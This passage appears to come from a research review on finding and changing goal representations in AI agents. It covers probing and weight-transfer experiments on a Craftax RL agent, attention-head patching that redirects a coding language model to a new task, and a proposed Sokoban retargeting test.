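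Another commenter argued that if someone changed the objective of the chess program Stockfish to having as many pawns as possible, its search would still work, but its endgame tables and its methods for judging who is winning would be useless. The commenter expected specialized heuristics to give such large speed-ups that a general system could not compete.

When the goal changes, as in the goal-swap test, a network that solves a relaxed problem for its current goal would compute new values, but a network that has stored its values would keep the old ones. An agent that searches using the old values would be slow to find a plan for the new goal, and an agent that only follows them would not change course.

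### Attempts to find and change goals

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) separates three tasks: finding what sets the goal of a search, working out how the agent encodes goals, and choosing a good goal. Even the first has proved hard. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tried it on a 5-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a more complex relative of Crafter. Probes predicted the agent's next achievement and the next item it would gather, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. Steering the agent towards other goals with the probes' vectors also failed.

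Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, then transferred the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for it to match the retrained copy on the new reward. Transferring the weights for two rewards usually made it pursue both. The researcher interprets this as strengthening separate reflexes, since there was no sign of a single search that could take any goal. The method also requires further training on the new reward, which retargeting is supposed to replace with a direct edit.

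Language models are a more promising case because they receive a different goal with almost every prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed the activations of a language model moving through a grid and found a rough map with the positions of the agent and its goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map.

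Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, also tested whether such a representation affects what the model does. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of small programming tasks and found 122 attention heads whose output represents the next task before the model starts on it. When they copied this output from a Python run into a run on an unfinished C++ program, the model began to carry out the same task in C++. This worked 96% of the time when they took the output from the indentation before the task's first line, counting partial implementations as successes.

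Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task description and comparing it with the code written so far, so it does not seem to carry the goal from word to word. They could make the model switch tasks halfway through by changing what the heads read from the description. The lasting copy of the goal is therefore in the prompt, as it is in a planner's input, and the activations hold only a temporary one. The heads were also partly redundant, since blocking the 122 heads' access to the task hardly affected performance, while blocking 250 reduced it sharply.

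This comes closer to retargeting than any result from the maze or Craftax agents, because the transferred goal led to different code suited to the new language. But the tasks were short and written out in the prompt, and the experiment does not show that the model searches for a way to complete them. It also does not show where a model would store a goal learned in training that does not appear in its input.

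Because the Sokoban network contains a known search, it would allow a test of where that search's objective is stored. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban because of the nature of the game, but a limited version seems possible. An experimenter could write the activations that mark a target onto an empty square and erase those at a real target, repeating the edit at every tick because the network receives the board as input again each time. If routes then extended backward from the false target, around walls, and the agent pushed a box there and left it, those activations would hold the search's objective. If the routes still led to the real target, at least some of the objective must be stored elsewhere.
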